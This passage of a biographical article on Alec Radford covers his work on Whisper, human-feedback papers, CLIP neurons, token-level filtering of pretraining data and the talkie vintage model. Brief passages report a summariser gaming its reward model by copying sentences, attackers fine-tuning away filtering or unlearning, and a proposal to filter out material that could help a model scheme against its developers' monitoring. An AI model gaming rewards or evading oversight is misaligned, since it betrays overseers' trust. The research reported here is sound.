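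Web transcripts are unreliable, and many come from other speech-recognition programs. The team wrote rules to remove the machine-generated ones, for example by looking for text entirely in capitals or without commas. They also checked that the transcript was in the same language as the audio, and inspected the sources on which an early version of Whisper made the most errors. "Weak supervision" in the title means training on labels that nobody has verified.

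The network is a standard encoder-decoder transformer, the design originally used for translation, in sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. A program cuts the audio into 30-second pieces and converts each into a chart of how strong each frequency is over time. An encoder processes the chart, and a decoder writes the text one token at a time. The decoder is in effect a language model that also uses the encoder's output.

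As with GPT-2, the task is specified within the text. Before the words, the decoder produces or receives a few special tokens. One identifies the language or indicates that nobody is speaking. Another selects transcription or translation into English, and a third can turn off time stamps. This lets a single network do work that had usually taken several separate programs.

The clearest test compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a system tuned to LibriSpeech. The table gives word error rates, meaning the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript.

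| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean audiobooks | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Common Voice, volunteers reading sentences | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| Switchboard, telephone conversations | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| CHiME-6, dinner parties | 65.8 | 25.5 |
| Average of all 13 tests other than clean LibriSpeech | 29.3 | 12.8 |

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 were level on the benchmark, but Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average elsewhere. This is probably because a network tuned to one collection of recordings learns its quirks, while Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio came from many sources that share few quirks. But the training data was not the only difference between the two systems. Whisper's decoder is also a language model, which helps it choose plausible words, and this version of wav2vec 2.0 had no language model. Radford and colleagues suspected that the decoder explained part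 of Whisper's advantage, but they left the question open.

Whisper also came close to professional transcribers. On 25 recordings, four human services beat it by a fraction of a percentage point, and a service that combined people with software beat it by 1.15 points.

For English, much less data would have done nearly as well. A medium-sized model trained on about 54,000 hours had an average error rate of 10.9%, and one trained on the full set, over 12 times as much, had 9.9%. In other languages, the error rate fell more, from 36.4% to 29.2%. Across languages, the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in training data, but most languages had less than 1,000 hours, and Whisper was still poor at many of them. Some of the data was also sorted into the wrong language automatically. Welsh appeared to have 9,000 hours of translated speech, more than French or Spanish, but most of it was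 English audio that the language detector had mistaken for Welsh.

As the models grew, they confused similar-sounding words less often, but the most serious failures, which had little to do with recognizing sounds, remained. The models still sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, skipped the first or last words of a segment, or produced a transcript "entirely unrelated to the actual audio". Invented transcripts are dangerous because they can be fluent, and a reader without the recording has no way to notice the error. Early versions also made up speaker names because many web transcripts include them, and the team corrected this by training on transcripts without names.

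The researchers added further safeguards for long recordings. If the output was very repetitive, or the network gave its own words a low probability, the program tried again with more randomness. These safeguards lowered the average error rate from 11.0% to 10.0%, and the researchers described them as a workaround.

OpenAI published Whisper's models and the code to run them. Three years later, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, still called Whisper the most prominent example of training on large amounts of imperfectly transcribed audio.

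### Safety and interpretability papers

Radford also co-authored four OpenAI papers, all led by other people, about training models on human judgements or understanding their internal workings.

Two of them concern learning from human preferences, an approach that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. People compare several outputs of a language model and choose the best. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates new outputs, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to produce more of the kind that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original state, because it could otherwise learn to write unnatural text that happens to score well.

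*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a version of GPT-2. The researchers used only 5,000 comparisons to train it to continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred the results to the original model's 86% of the time. With 60,000 comparisons for summarising, the model became a "smart copier" that mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some of the people judging the summaries used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Radford was fifth of eight authors.

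In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised the labelling more closely and used larger models. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The researchers said they were motivated partly by long-term concern about AI systems that do not do what people want. The paper marks seven of its nine authors as part of a joint project of OpenAI's Reflection team, and Radford is one of the other two.

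The other two papers examine what the units inside a network represent, as the work on the sentiment neuron had. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues, including Radford, found units in CLIP that became active for the same concept in different forms. One responded to pictures of Spider-Man, photographs of spiders and the written word "spider". CLIP's sensitivity to writing also made it easy to fool. When the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

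In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4's internal signals. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's signals from a few active features at a time, chosen from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. The team trained one with 16 million features, and larger autoencoders generally did better on their measures. But when the rebuilt signals replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing. Many features still lacked a single clear meaning.

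Sutskever and Jeffrey Wu, Radford's co-authors on GPT-2, also worked on this paper. According to its statement of contributions, Radford had a small advisory role. He suggested adding a term to the scaling formula for the error that remains no matter how large the autoencoder gets. He also advised on optimisation, scaling and a test of whether single features can predict known properties of a text, such as its sentiment.

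## What has he done since leaving OpenAI?

Radford left OpenAI in December 2024, after more than eight years. The news came out on 19 December. The online encyclopedia IQ.wiki reports that he planned to do independent research while still working with OpenAI and other AI developers. Altman, who had compared him to Einstein, said many current advances in AI trace back to his work. According to the news site Coinlive, Altman also called him humble, warm and thoughtful, and hoped to collaborate with him again. Altman was praising a departing employee, but the GPT papers support his point about Radford's influence.

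Around March 2025 Radford became an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Bob McGrew, another former OpenAI research leader, joined with him, according to Wikipedia's article on Radford. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes several key employees leaving the company to return to OpenAI within a week in January 2026. One was Luke Metz, Radford's friend from Olin and co-author on DCGAN. It is unclear whether Radford still advises the company. His paper from early 2026 gives his affiliation as "Independent".

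### The copyright case

On 25 February 2025 Radford received a subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or documents, in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. Gülen's *Alec Radford leaves OpenAI and now he's being pulled into a lawsuit* (2025) reports that a 4 March filing in a federal court in California made it public. Sarah Silverman, Paul Tremblay and Michael Chabon are among the authors suing, according to Today's General Counsel's *OpenAI Researcher Subpoenaed in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). They allege that OpenAI infringed their copyrights by training its models on their books.

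Radford was an obvious person to ask because he had trained the first GPT on thousands of self-published books and helped collect GPT-3's training data. Authors suing OpenAI have also pursued other former employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Authors Suing OpenAI Over ChatGPT Want Anthropic Founders’ Files*, they want the files of Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, partly to learn what OpenAI chose to disclose about where its data came from.

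It is not publicly known whether Radford testified. The authors' case has since joined news publishers' suits in a combined proceeding in New York, which Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) lists as *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. In November 2025 the two sides were still disputing evidence, including whether OpenAI must hand over logs from its AI systems.

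### Filtering training data by the token

In early 2026, Radford and Neil Rathi, a researcher at Anthropic and Stanford, published a study of filtering training data for safety. Radford had previously filtered GPT-3's training data, mainly for quality.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to prevent a language model from acquiring particular abilities by keeping the relevant text out of pretraining. Developers usually try to make a model safe after pretraining, by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by using "unlearning" methods intended to erase particular knowledge. But users can get around refusals with carefully worded prompts, and anyone with a copy of the model can often restore the erased knowledge with a little fine-tuning.

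Other researchers had already filtered whole documents, for example those on biological and chemical weapons. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, partly because GPT-2 had learned some French from short quotations in English pages. This suggested that a few words in an otherwise unrelated document can teach a model something. To catch such fragments, a document filter has to discard a lot of harmless text around them.

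They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. A developer worried about biological weapons would face a similar problem, because researchers want help with ordinary biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

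#### How the filter works

Nobody had labelled the medical tokens in these pages, so Rathi and Radford produced the labels automatically:

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Radford had advised on at OpenAI, built for a Google model called Gemma 2. One of Anthropic's Claude models described each feature in words, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding poor descriptions, they had 600 features.
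2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of those features were very active on it, at four or more standard deviations above their average.
3. They also labelled a token next to a medical one if any medical feature was active on it at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. This captures the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not only the word "catheter".
4. Running this process on all the training text would have cost too much. They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a cheaper classifier, which could then label the rest.

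The classifier uses the internal signals of two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. It needs the words on both sides because "virus" might refer to a disease or a computer program. The final version differed from the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. Those labels contain errors, so this is only a rough measure of the classifier's accuracy.

In ordinary pretraining, as with GPT, every token counts equally towards the sum that training raises. With the filter, the sum becomes

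sum of m × log P(token | the tokens before it)

where m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The network therefore gets no direct practice at predicting medical words. In the milder version, called loss masking, it can still use them as context for the words that follow. In the stricter version, called removal, a placeholder replaces them, so the network never receives them at all. Removal leaves gaps in the text but proved more effective.

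#### What it removed and what it cost

Rathi and Radford compared token filters with document filters by training 521-million-parameter models on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. Among models that predicted medical text equally badly, those trained with token filters predicted biology text better.

Filtering also became more effective as models grew. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

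The 7,000-fold figure somewhat exaggerates the practical effect, because it measures what the filter stops the model from practising. Rathi and Radford recognised this problem and also gave the largest models questions to answer. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

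They also tested the models on common health questions from the public, with Claude judging the answers. Token filtering reduced correct answers tenfold according to the paper's main text, and up to twentyfold according to a caption. Some answers were fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Next they simulated an attacker who has a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on medical text until it does as well as an unfiltered one. For the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method. Loss masking took three times as much as RMU, and document filtering one and a half times. But as models grew, the attack required less fine-tuning relative to pretraining, whichever defence they used. Filtering weakened more slowly than unlearning, but a determined attacker with enough medical text can still teach the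 model medicine.

A model trained without data on a dangerous subject might also fail to identify questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

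They suspect that the token-filtered model learns to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough for a blanket refusal but not for finer distinctions. Filtered models had trouble telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow one filtered subject and block another.

#### Limits

Dangerous knowledge may be harder to isolate than medicine, which is a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary. The classifier detects words about medicine, but the aim is to remove whatever makes the model better at medicine. Some text could improve that ability without mentioning medicine, and the classifier would miss it.

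Rathi and Radford also deliberately flipped some labels and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text and training a larger model, but this also lowers performance on everything else. The labels in these experiments came from systems far more capable than the models being trained, but a leading laboratory training its most advanced model has no such system to use.

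The largest model in the study was small by current standards. Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse with much more capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from documents a search tool supplies during use. They therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

They suggest that a company could offer the public a model filtered of knowledge with both good and bad uses, and give trusted users a complete one. The company could make the complete model by adding the missing material later instead of training from scratch. They call filtering "a safer option" as long as safeguards added after pretraining remain weak. They also propose filtering out material that might help a model scheme against its developers, such as descriptions of the tests and monitoring used to catch it, but did not try this. Radford has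 made no known individual statement on AI risk since leaving OpenAI, so these jointly written proposals are the closest thing to one.

### talkie

Radford's other project of 2026 was talkie, a language model trained on writing from before 1931, which he made with Nick Levine and David Duvenaud. It was released on 27 April (Digital Humanities Now, *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?*, 2026). In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call it the largest "vintage" model they know of, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text. The text is in English and comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

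The team ended the training text at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. The model therefore avoids the dispute over training data that drew Radford into the authors' lawsuit. Anyone can download it under an open licence. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed this in his blog post *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) and hoped the team would release the training text too.

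The main scientific purpose is to distinguish what a model can work out from what was in its training data. Models trained on the web may have already seen a test's questions or very similar ones. A model trained on no text from after 1930 cannot have seen a modern programming test. Researchers could ask it to predict later events or inventions. Comparing it with ordinary models might show which of their behaviors come from human language in general and which come from the web.

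#### What the early tests found

In one test, the researchers used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. They calculated how surprising each was to the model:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) ÷ length of the description in bytes

A higher value means the text was harder for the model to predict. The values rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This gives some idea of how quickly the model gets worse at predicting events further in the future, but changes in vocabulary could produce a similar pattern.

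To compare talkie more fairly with modern models, the team trained a second model with the same design and amount of computing on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. On average, talkie did worse than this model, but about half of the gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects.

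They also tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from examples. They showed models of several sizes some short Python programs, then gave them new problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than the web-trained ones but improved slowly with size.

Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model received a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places in the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the line and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but one changed character in 100 attempts is weak evidence, and they agree that the ability is not yet notable.

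#### Leaks and bad scans

Modern text was hard to keep out of the training data because some documents carry the wrong date and old books often have later introductions or footnotes. The team built a classifier that looks for words and phrases from later periods, but it missed some modern text. When asked about the president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. It had also learned some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

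These leaks undercut the announcement's claim that vintage models are "contamination-free by construction". They especially affect the test of historical surprise, because training on text about the 1940s makes that decade less surprising to the model than it should be. They matter much less for the programming test, unless pages about computers also got into the training data.

Text quality was the other major problem. The texts were all printed on paper, and older scanning software turns many pages into wrong letters and stray symbols. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI-based scanners are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts, so the team is building its own.

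Modern influence also entered when the researchers turned talkie into a chatbot. They first trained it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude to rate the model's replies and trained it towards the ones that scored well. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles. The chatbot therefore doesn't write purely like someone from 1930, and the original model is a better choice for researchers who want that.

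#### Reception and plans

Some historians have reservations about talkie. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports a critique by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack, who found serious methodological and historical distortions. Its headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist. Radford and his co-authors had warned that talkie reflects the values of its sources and can produce offensive text. They had also thanked Farr, one of the critics, for helpful discussions.

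The historian Benjamin Breen has used talkie for an experiment that recalls Radford's work on the sentiment neuron. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, he turned individual units up or down while asking the model who it was. Its answers included an Egyptian cleanser of sins and Rebellion personified. The answers Breen highlights are not typical, because an AI system selected many of them for being surprising.

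Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and Anthropic supported talkie with money and computing power. The team planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. It also estimated that it could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In mid-September the project's website still described the GPT-3-level model as a plan. The project's list of downloads, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, includes only the original model, its chat version and the web-trained twin.
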